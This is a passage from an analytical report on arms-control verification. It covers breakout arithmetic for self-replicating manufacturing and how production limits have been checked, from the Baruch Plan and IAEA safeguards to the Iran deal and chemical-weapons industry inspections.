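This is a lower bound because it assumes that expansion takes nothing away from weapons output. In reality, a machine cannot make weapons while it is making parts for another machine. The fastest strategy for a plant with this constraint is to expand at full speed and then switch entirely to weapons for the last 1.44 doubling times. The table gives results for both assumptions, again with W = 10,000. The last column assumes that inspectors are ten times as good at finding hidden capacity, so the cheat starts with capacity for 10 weapons a year instead of 100.

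| Doubling time | Lower bound, C = 100 | Expand first, then switch, C = 100 | Lower bound, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| One year | 6.1 years | 7.6 years | 9.4 years |
| One month | 9.7 months | 11.1 months | 13.0 months |
| 1,000 seconds | 5.9 hours | 6.3 hours | 6.8 hours |

Better inspection makes a breakout take ten times as long if production capacity is fixed, but adds only 3.3 doubling times if capacity grows exponentially. Because doubling times vary, that delay is more than three years in one case and less than an hour in another.

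The formula also gives the amount of hidden capacity a treaty can tolerate. Suppose the members need two years to detect, decide and respond. If hidden plants cannot grow, inspectors can miss a capacity of up to 5,000 weapons a year. If capacity doubles every year, they can miss about 2,300 weapons a year. If it doubles every month, they would have to find a plant so small that, without growing, it would need 200 years to make one weapon. No inspector could do that, so the members would have to shorten their reaction time.

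A factory becomes easier to find as it expands. If inspectors were certain to notice it once it could make 1,000 weapons a year, they would have 2.8 years left if its capacity doubled every year, a little over six months if it doubled every month, and less than five hours if it doubled every 1,000 seconds.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a mature, metre-scale nanofactory could make enough parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, if it had adequate energy and cooling. He calculated that a device moving parts at 10 centimetres a second, with the parts one nanometre apart, could perform about 100 million reactions a second. He then divided that rate by 100 to allow for the larger machinery that combines the small pieces. His estimate leaves out the work of fitting the parts together, and no experiment has tested it.

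### Gubrud's argument for instability

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud assumed that the basic machines of molecular manufacturing could copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of matter or energy, then build a second set of machines to make the weapons. He thought the whole build-up might take as little as a day.

Suppose two equally advanced states own such machines and one starts its build-up one generation, or fifteen minutes, before the other. From then on it has about twice as many machines, and soon about twice as many weapons. A state that starts an hour late is behind by sixteen to one. Gubrud thinks even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed, so neither government could safely wait while the other was building. The second state could catch up only once the leader ran out of resources.

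A late start has a more lasting effect when production capacity keeps doubling than when it is fixed, as in ordinary factories. If two states can each build 100 weapons a month and one starts a month late, it remains 100 weapons behind, and that gap matters less as both arsenals grow. If capacity keeps doubling, the ratio between the arsenals stays the same and the absolute gap grows. That ratio depends on the delay divided by the doubling time. A month's delay leaves a state only about 6 per cent behind if capacity doubles every year, but with half as many weapons as its rival if capacity doubles every month.

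Gubrud also expects a large arsenal to make crises more dangerous. In the oceans and in space, where no border separates the two sides, their weapons would mingle. With more weapons, each would be closer to its nearest opponent, and a surprise attack would take less time. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, but the victim's order to hit back would take time to reach its weapons.

The argument is strongest where numbers decide the outcome, but Gubrud's own figures on nuclear weapons show that numbers don't always decide it. He estimates that states had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have made several times as many without an intolerable burden. They had no reason to make more. A state whose nuclear forces could survive an attack might likewise tolerate a rival with ten times as many drones. Gubrud replies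 that molecular manufacturing could weaken nuclear deterrence by supplying deep shelters for whole populations and interceptors in almost any number. Those defenses would require further inventions, whereas his point about lost generations follows from the doubling time alone.

### What would slow a replicating factory

Energy is the clearest physical limit. If making a kilogram of product takes 100 megajoules, a round number in line with Drexler's comparison with metal smelting, a one-tonne nanofactory that copies itself in 1,000 seconds would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. After ten doublings, in less than three hours, the factory and its copies would need about 100 gigawatts, the output of roughly a hundred large power stations. Exponential growth at this speed would therefore soon stop unless the machines also built their own power supply.

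Once power is the bottleneck, capacity is fixed again and W / C applies, with C now equal to the available power divided by the energy needed for each weapon. A site with 100 megawatts could make a kilogram of product every second. It would need more than three years to make 10,000 10-tonne armoured vehicles, but only 28 hours to make 10,000 10-kilogram drones. Even a site drawing 160 kilowatts, which a medium-sized commercial building might use, could make those drones in two years. Monitoring power would help verify a limit on heavy weapons, but it could easily miss a dangerous number of light ones.

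The need for cooling would probably slow the machines before the power ran out. If they used five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy, as Drexler suggests, 80 to 90 per cent of it would end up as heat. The one-tonne machine would have to shed 80 to 90 megawatts from a volume of perhaps a cubic metre. A more spacious design would be easier to cool but would take longer to copy. Even with a doubling time of a full day, 86 times as long as Drexler's figure, the lower bound in the example with W = 10,000 and C = 100 would be only about 15 days.

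Feedstock is a better bottleneck early on. Gubrud expects the first systems to be slower, to consume specialised materials and more energy, and to need special facilities such as vats of fluid. Inspectors could look for the facilities and count deliveries of the materials. Like Drexler, he thinks later systems would take materials from their surroundings. He also expects them to build any special facilities themselves, so both checks would stop working as the technology improved.

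Faster factories do not shorten the time needed for testing and training. Untested weapons may fail, and crews need months of practice. But a patient state that plans to cheat can do much of this work beforehand, as Germany did when it prepared submarine crews abroad, and a production limit that permits prototypes gives it the opportunity. Autonomous weapons would need no crews, and a state could copy tested software into any number of them.

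Gubrud sees people as the main limit on military production today because they tire, make mistakes and resist futile arms races. He expects advanced AI to remove this limit even if molecular manufacturing never works. A fully automated industry could in principle build more of itself, although he expects ordinary factories to replicate much more slowly than nanofactories. A doubling time of a few years would leave room for diplomacy, but one of a few weeks would leave very little.

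### What an agreement should limit

Production limits suit weapons whose factories take years to build and draw on machines and skills from elsewhere in the economy. Examples include warships, aircraft, large missiles and nuclear weapons that depend on uranium enrichment plants. Converting civilian industry can expand arms production quickly for a while, but only as far as existing suitable plants allow. For these weapons, inspectors can estimate how much capacity they may have missed, and negotiators can leave a margin for error. The estimate should include designs, tools and experienced workers, since Krupp used them to recover.

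If capacity could double within months, a ceiling on weapons output would be safe only if treaty members had agreed beforehand how to respond to a suspected violation. They might authorise neighbours to start production as soon as inspectors lose access to a site, without waiting for proof of a violation. This would shorten the decision time, but a false alarm could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

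When production capacity doubles in hours or less, a ceiling on weapons is not enough, because a state could produce none and still be able to build a large arsenal in a day. The agreement would have to limit the self-expanding machinery, for example by forbidding general-purpose nanofactories outside monitored sites or by allowing only machines that cannot make parts for copies of themselves. The restricted nanofactories that Drexler described would satisfy such a rule if their permitted products excluded both weapons and nanofactory parts.

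Despite his bleaker account of the arms race, Gubrud argues that states can verify a promise not to mass-produce arms or prepare the facilities for doing so, if they let their treaty partners station monitoring equipment on their territory. The arithmetic supports him for the early systems he describes, because their special facilities would take time to build and would be visible during construction. For mature nanofactories, it supports him only if the monitors can also find the small machines from which a build-up would start.

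## Nuclear weapons: controlling material, plants and components

Production limits are easier to apply to nuclear weapons than to mature nanofactories, because nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction and is hard to make. Weapon builders use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors or to about 90 per cent for most weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the rest of the fuel. Since 1946 governments have proposed joint ownership of these plants, audited them, and in one case capped the number of enrichment machines. They have also posted inspectors at the gates of missile factories.

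### International ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the State Department, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee appointed a panel of five consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. Two months later Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed putting the dangerous parts of the industry under international ownership. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

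The consultants had first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Much of the process is the same for making atomic power and making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its plants. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. They also expected inspectors who did only police work to fall behind the science and be unable to search effectively for kinds of factories they didn't know about.

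The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or building the weapon. Only the authority would mine and enrich uranium, produce plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives meant to make it useless for bombs.

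Under the consultants' ownership plan, a national uranium mine would itself be a violation, so an inspector would not have to prove what the ore was for, as they would under a treaty that banned only the bomb. The consultants wanted such danger signals to appear early enough for other nations to act, as the breakout condition requires.

A host country could still seize the authority's plants. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs.

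Denaturing turned out to be a weak point. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter, 1996), a study for the Stimson Center, explains that every nuclear fuel cycle involves material that a fairly simple chemical separation can make usable in weapons. Many of the power reactors that the consultants had classed as safe therefore should have been classed as dangerous. The consultants had expected the classification to change and wanted the authority to revise it. But by 1996 more than 430 power reactors were running in over 30 countries, and Fetter thought it impractical to bring them all under one owner. He considered it more realistic to internationalise only enrichment, reprocessing and the manufacture of some fuels.

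### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch presented the official American version to the United Nations in June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and added punishments that no great power could veto. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. A veto could delay a decision indefinitely, so the plan would have failed when it was needed.

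The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its territory and accept limits on its own programme while the United States was still armed. Acheson's committee saw a disadvantage for the United States too, estimating that the information other governments needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a determined five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

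The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI), says the plan was effectively dead within weeks. It explains that the United States feared Soviet troops in Europe while its own forces were going home, and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

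Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about the American negotiators' rigidity. But giving way on the veto might not have been enough to secure a deal. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. By 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build one, so the plan came too late to be preventive arms control.

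### How safeguards work

Governments eventually accepted a system that leaves the plants under national control and relies on auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the audits, which it calls safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

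The state first submits a declaration describing each plant, and it reports how much nuclear material the plant holds and every change in that amount. Inspectors check the plant's design to learn how much material it can process and by which routes material could leave. They then measure the material, counting fuel rods one by one and weighing and sampling powders and liquids. They also use radiation detectors to check that the contents of containers match their labels.

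Inspectors cannot watch every container all year, so they put seals on those that should stay shut and install cameras where material might move. If a seal is intact, they can conclude that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement and reuse that measurement. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they may have to remeasure all the material it covered.

At the end of an accounting period they draw up a material balance:

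**material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the period with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and has 217 kg left. It should have 220 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The inspectors compare the missing amount with the error expected from the instruments and investigate if it is too large.

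The agency's yardstick is the significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for its first nuclear explosive after losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of one such quantity. They set the deadline by how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into a weapon component:

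| Material diverted | Goal for detecting it |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | Within one month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | Within three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Within one year |

Fetter considers these standards too loose for a world where the nuclear powers have disarmed. The US Energy Department has stated that 4 kg of plutonium could hypothetically be enough for one device, so he would lower the quantities. He would also cut the one-month goal to a week or less, because a country with experience building bombs could turn diverted material into a component within days.

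### What accounting cannot settle

Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the inspectors' annual balance is uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a diversion, they will have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only when about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, is missing.

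More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. In a month the plant would process about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. By the same calculation, and ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant, inspectors could expect to notice a loss of about 20 kg.

A thief who took 0.67 kg a month would have 8 kg after a year, and the uncertainty in the annual balance would be large enough to hide the loss. Random errors partly cancel, so twelve independent monthly errors would leave an uncertainty of about 23 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every month, the uncertainty remains the full 80 kg.

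Fetter thought that large reprocessing plants would strain the technology even under the existing standards. He recommended sensors that track material through the plant almost continuously, and suggested that operators might send the agency all their data as they collect it. He thought inspectors need to know as much about a plant as the people who run it. Barnard and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 1946 and used it to argue for ownership.

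Cameras, seals and radiation detectors make it harder to steal plutonium unnoticed, because a thief has to carry it past them. As of 1996, Fetter knew of no state that had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. He thought the safeguards were why states that cheated preferred to build secret plants.

Material accounting is hardest when inspectors have to reconstruct past production. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, began dismantling them secretly in 1990, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After it disclosed the programme in 1993, the IAEA had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. The enrichment plant had produced much less than its design allowed, which officials attributed mainly to accidents and to work on reactor fuel. Handwritten operating records agreed with the declaration to within one significant quantity.

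The material balance was far less precise, because the operators had kept poor records of how much uranium-235 remained in the plant's waste. The site held some 370 tonnes of this waste in about 600 cylinders. Testing it would have reduced the uncertainty a good deal, but the agency decided the extra confidence was not worth the expense.

South Africa had produced only a few hundred kilograms of material, and its government wanted to be believed. Fetter notes that the largest stockpiles are about a thousand times bigger. He expects estimates of them to be uncertain by at least several per cent, which could be enough material for hundreds of warheads. Inspectors' work is much easier if they start before production does, because the opening stock is then zero. This favours setting limits while a technology is still in development, provided it has some ingredient that inspectors can count.

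### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

The material balance does not include undeclared plants. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found an extensive weapons programme. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including an electromagnetic process that American engineers had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

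Fetter blamed the failure mainly on the agency's inability to detect undeclared facilities. The agency had little authority to visit them at short notice and could not concentrate its efforts on the states that worried it most. He recommended that governments share satellite images and other intelligence, that safeguards begin at the uranium mine, and that inspectors take environmental samples and get quicker access to undeclared sites.

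The model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997, introduced much of this. A state that accepts the protocol declares its uranium mines, its manufacture of certain sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its fuel-cycle research, even when that research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs or samples that may reveal traces of nuclear work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that is planning to cheat can decline to join.

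Secret reprocessing plants are easier to detect than secret enrichment plants. Instruments thousands of kilometres downwind can pick up gases from an ordinary reprocessing plant, and trapping those gases is difficult and expensive. Enrichment releases very little. Particles from a commercial enrichment plant may travel tens of kilometres, but Fetter expects that a small plant that took precautions would go undetected unless it had an accident.

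Controls could also start at the mine. One significant quantity requires about 5 to 10 tonnes of yellowcake, the concentrated uranium that leaves the mill, so five weapons a year would need 25 to 50 tonnes. For a typical producing country, this is at least 1 per cent of annual output and often more than 10 per cent. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare the location and capacity of their mines, but it does not subject the ore to the detailed accounting that applies later in the process.

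Inspectors have had less success detecting the design and assembly of weapons. The United States could not identify specific sites for this work in Iraq, South Africa or North Korea, but was much better at finding where those countries made fissile material. This supports controlling production rather than laboratory work. Fetter favored extending accounting to tritium and enriched lithium, which have few other uses, but thought it impractical for beryllium, explosives and high-speed switches because civilian industry uses them too widely.

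### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Delivery vehicles such as missiles contain no rare material for inspectors to weigh, but some are too large to leave a factory unnoticed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and never make them again. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still making the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, and a satellite could not tell which missile was inside a closed container.

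From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock. They could stop and measure any vehicle or railway wagon big enough to carry a forbidden missile, and later they also X-rayed the containers. Several times a year they could have a container opened. Soviet inspectors did similar work at Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

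The one serious dispute came in 1990, when the Soviet side moved several missiles out of Votkinsk before the two governments had agreed on how to operate the new X-ray machine. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until the end of 2009.

Gate monitoring reveals little about a factory's methods, since the inspectors stay outside the workshops. But they learn only what leaves through that gate, so they cannot tell how fast the plant could work in an emergency or detect production at a second plant. The INF and START treaties therefore combined data on missiles and their production sites with visits to the declared sites and to suspicious places elsewhere, as Fetter (1998) describes in a later draft of *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

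The method also depends on the weapon being large. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore ordinary cars because none could hold a missile. At a factory that made 10-kg drones, almost any vehicle could carry several, so inspectors would have to search nearly everything.

### The limits on Iran's centrifuges

Of these arrangements, the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers came closest to a ceiling on production capacity. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, tall cylinders that enrich uranium by spinning at very high speed to separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. The US government estimated that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and the negotiators wanted to extend this to at least a year. This period, called the breakout time, does not include the time needed to build the bomb.

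For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at one site. It had to put most of the rest into storage under IAEA seal. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the form that centrifuges process) enriched to that level. It also agreed to remove the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium.

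By a rough calculation, Iran would need about a year under these limits to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. An IR-1 centrifuge performs perhaps 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would perform about 4,550 a year and need 14 months. If Iran used its permitted stock first, it would need a little under 12 months.

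This also shows why the agreement had to limit both centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium. If Iran had kept a large stock of partly enriched uranium, it would already have done much of the enrichment work. Even without such a stock, Iran could have started from natural uranium and finished enriching it in three or four months if it had four times as many centrifuges.

The agreement also covered the supply chain for centrifuges and uranium. Inspectors would monitor Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, the fast-spinning parts of a centrifuge, and the equipment that makes them for 20 years, and its uranium concentrate for 25 years. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would therefore have needed a secret parts workshop and a secret mine or foreign supply of uranium. Technologies that can expand their own production capacity would need similar controls, because a count of finished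 machines soon goes out of date if nobody monitors the workshops that make them.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring of its workshops, and in 2022 it removed the agency's cameras. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, but the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made or estimate what it might have hidden.

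By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and Iran had already done almost all the work of enriching it to weapons grade. The time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb had fallen from the agreement's one year to days or weeks.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States bombed the main enrichment plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 the United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany. In October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement.

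In November 2025 the IAEA reported that inspectors had returned to some of Iran's undamaged facilities but not to the bombed enrichment sites, and that it could not verify the country's stock of enriched uranium. Once regular measurements have been interrupted, old camera records and seals are of little use. To restore a verified count in 2026, inspectors would have to find the material and measure it again, and 440 kg of uranium fits into a few dozen containers small enough to move by car. They would also have to work out how many centrifuges Iran had made since 2021, largely from workshop records that nobody had checked at the time.

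### The missing fissile material treaty and the end of New START

The agreement with Iran bound one country, whereas a fissile material cut-off treaty would forbid every country that joined to produce more plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate it in 1995. The Conference's members have formally negotiated the text for only a few weeks, in 1998.

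The main dispute is over existing stocks. Pakistan has fewer resources than India and argues that a ban on new production alone would freeze India's advantage. India has been allowed to import uranium for civilian reactors since 2008, and Pakistan also objects that this lets India save its own uranium for weapons. The Conference decides by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block the talks since 2009. Other governments also disagree about stocks. In 2004 the United States declared that nobody could verify the treaty effectively, but it later reversed that position. Meanwhile, several nuclear powers have stopped production voluntarily.

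A production ban is most attractive to states that already have enough fissile material. The United States and Russia would give up little, since both have far more than they need for their present arsenals, but Pakistan would be accepting a permanent disadvantage. A treaty that also covered existing stocks would answer Pakistan's objection, but inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of production, with much larger uncertainties than in South Africa.

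New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, never capped production. Its expiry in February 2026 ended the legal ceilings on deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, the twice-yearly data exchanges, the right to inspect bases, and the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites. The treaty had also required each government to tell the other when a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Without these notices, each has to estimate the other's production rate from its own intelligence.

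Much of this had stopped working before the treaty expired. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but they are of little help with warheads, which are small and leave the factory under cover. Fetter notes that in 1992 the US Central Intelligence Agency put the Russian arsenal at 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. The quickest way for either country to enlarge its deployed forces would be to load warheads it already has in storage onto existing missiles, which requires no factory production.

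### Rebuilding after disarmament

If the nuclear powers ever gave up their weapons, they would still know how to make them. Fetter estimated in 1996 how quickly different countries could do so after a decision to leave a disarmament agreement:

| What the country starts with | Time needed to obtain fissile material |
|---|---|
| Little or no nuclear industry, in a developing country | Five years or more, including the bomb |
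| General industry but no nuclear plants | One to two years |
| A power reactor or large research reactor | Six to twelve months |
| A reprocessing or enrichment plant | One to two months |
| A stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None |

Designing and making the bomb might take a former nuclear power one month and another industrial country up to a year, but most of this work could be done while the material was being produced. The total time therefore depends mostly on a country's stocks and plants. A country that gives up its enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as its stocks moves from the bottom of the table to one of the middle rows, which gives its neighbours several months of warning.

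These times apply to a first weapon or a small batch. Fetter and Oelrich argue in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* that a cheating state would need several dozen deliverable weapons, perhaps as many as a hundred, to gain a real military advantage. It would need enough to threaten the forces sent against it and stop other states from rearming, even if some weapons failed or were destroyed in an attack.

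They support this with a count of about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear side prevailed in three-quarters of them, but they think its superior conventional forces explain every success except the Berlin crisis of 1948. They concede that the count leaves out crises that nuclear weapons prevented. It is also weak evidence about a cheat who would be the only nuclear power in the world, and a government within range of even one hidden bomb might not find their argument reassuring.

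Fetter and Oelrich expect that other countries would take between six months and two years to rebuild their arsenals after a cheating country revealed its own. The prospect of losing its advantage so soon should discourage a country from cheating. For the same reason, some analysts want former nuclear powers to keep the capacity to rebuild. Fetter describes an arrangement in which each would store plutonium cores and other bomb parts separately, under international monitoring. If one country removed its parts, alarms would alert the rest, and they would assemble their own weapons.

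As with spare arms plants, a quicker response would also mean a shorter breakout time. States would ask to keep design laboratories and plants for weapon components, and these legal activities could hide a secret programme. Fetter sees the arrangement as a possible step towards fuller disarmament, if states can agree on rules for a crisis. The stores would have to survive a surprise attack, so he suggests burying them deep, using several sites or preparing to disperse the parts quickly. But if a government dispersed its bomb parts to protect them during a crisis, this would look to its rivals much like the start of rearmament.

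## Chemical and biological weapons: inspecting a civilian industry

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on two materials that few companies need, but the ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ink, plastics, pesticides and medicines, and thousands of ordinary plants handle them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, nevertheless provides for regular inspection of civilian industry as well as banning the weapons completely. It has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks whether they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans its weapons completely but has no inspectorate.

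### A ban backed by limits on production

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every step from the development of chemical weapons to their use. It treats any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference, explains that the owner's intention determines whether a chemical is a weapon, even if the treaty doesn't name it. The criterion therefore also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb, and a waterworks that held fifty years' supply would have to justify the amount.

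Members also had to declare any plant that had made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, close it, and then destroy it or convert it to civilian work. These duties do not cover plants that could make less than one tonne of agent a year. The OPCW's published rules require a state's annual plan to specify the capacity, buildings and equipment it will destroy. A converted plant must be no easier to convert back to making weapons than any other civilian plant.

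The treaty comes closest to a numerical production limit in its rules for the most dangerous agents. A member may hold a total of no more than one tonne of them, for research, medicine or protective work such as testing gas masks. It may make them in quantity only at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres. Inspectors can check the size of a vessel at any time, but they could catch a forbidden batch only while it was there.

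For the rest of the industry the treaty sets no ceiling. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and requires more reporting and inspection as the risk rises:

| Group | Examples | Yearly amount at which a plant must be declared | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Nearly any production | Every declared facility |
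| Schedule 2: precursors and agents with modest civilian use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most; 1 kg or 100 kg for the most toxic | 10 tonnes for most; 10 kg or 1 tonne for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

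The fourth group is included because a plant that makes an ordinary pesticide may have equipment suitable for making a nerve agent, even if it has never handled a listed chemical.

### One plant through an inspection cycle

Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol for the dye industry. The chemical is also a precursor of mustard gas, so it is on Schedule 2. The plant could make 100 tonnes a year and usually makes about 60, which is well above the inspection threshold.

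The cycle starts about two months before the new year, when the company tells its government how much it expects to make. By the end of March it reports what it made, used, exported and imported in the year just ended. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records which members have met these deadlines. A national authority collects the figures and passes them to the OPCW. Britain's authority is part of the energy ministry and also handles licences and inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

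After the first declaration, inspectors make an initial visit to learn the layout and the process. They normally draw up an agreement with the government about how later visits will work at that site. Some years later, the OPCW announces a routine inspection at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant. The team can stay for up to 96 hours.

The plant's managers first brief the inspectors on the process and on safety. The inspectors then follow the chemical through the site, from the raw-material tanks along the pipes to the reactors, then to storage and waste treatment. They must verify that nobody is making a Schedule 1 agent, that the quantities match the declaration, and that no thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use. They look for equipment the process does not need, such as unusually strong ventilation, and may take samples.

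Chemical weapons inspectors also draw up a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do. If 400 kg of thiodiglycol is missing, they check the batch logs, waste records and customers' invoices for it. Spillage and inaccurate gauges could easily account for a loss of that size, and the treaty has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors' significant quantity to serve as a threshold for concern.

Within a day of finishing, the team gives the government its preliminary findings in writing. It completes the full report within ten days of the inspection. The government can add comments, and the report goes to the Director-General within thirty days of the inspection. If the government still cannot explain a discrepancy, the Director-General takes it to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states.

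Even if an inspection finds everything in order, the company still has 40 tonnes of legal unused capacity, which its own government could order it to use the week after the inspectors leave. The inspection shows that the plant was not part of a weapons programme that year, but it lengthens the breakout time only by making an early start riskier.

### The record in numbers

NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, reports that eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all since destroyed, and that fourteen states declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Seven of the converted plants remain under OPCW monitoring. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023. The treaty's original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible to 2012, but burning or neutralising the agents safely was much slower and more expensive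 than governments had expected.

The figures for industry are smaller. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reports 200 industrial inspections planned for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, when the number would return to its level before the pandemic. Inspectors took samples for analysis on only six of the 2025 missions. About 130 of that year's inspections were for plants in the fourth group, which make unlisted organic chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected roughly once in thirty years. If a government misused one of them for two years, the chance of a routine visit in that time would be about 6 per cent. The OPCW weights its selection towards riskier plants, which improves the odds somewhat, but the detection time in the breakout condition is still very long.

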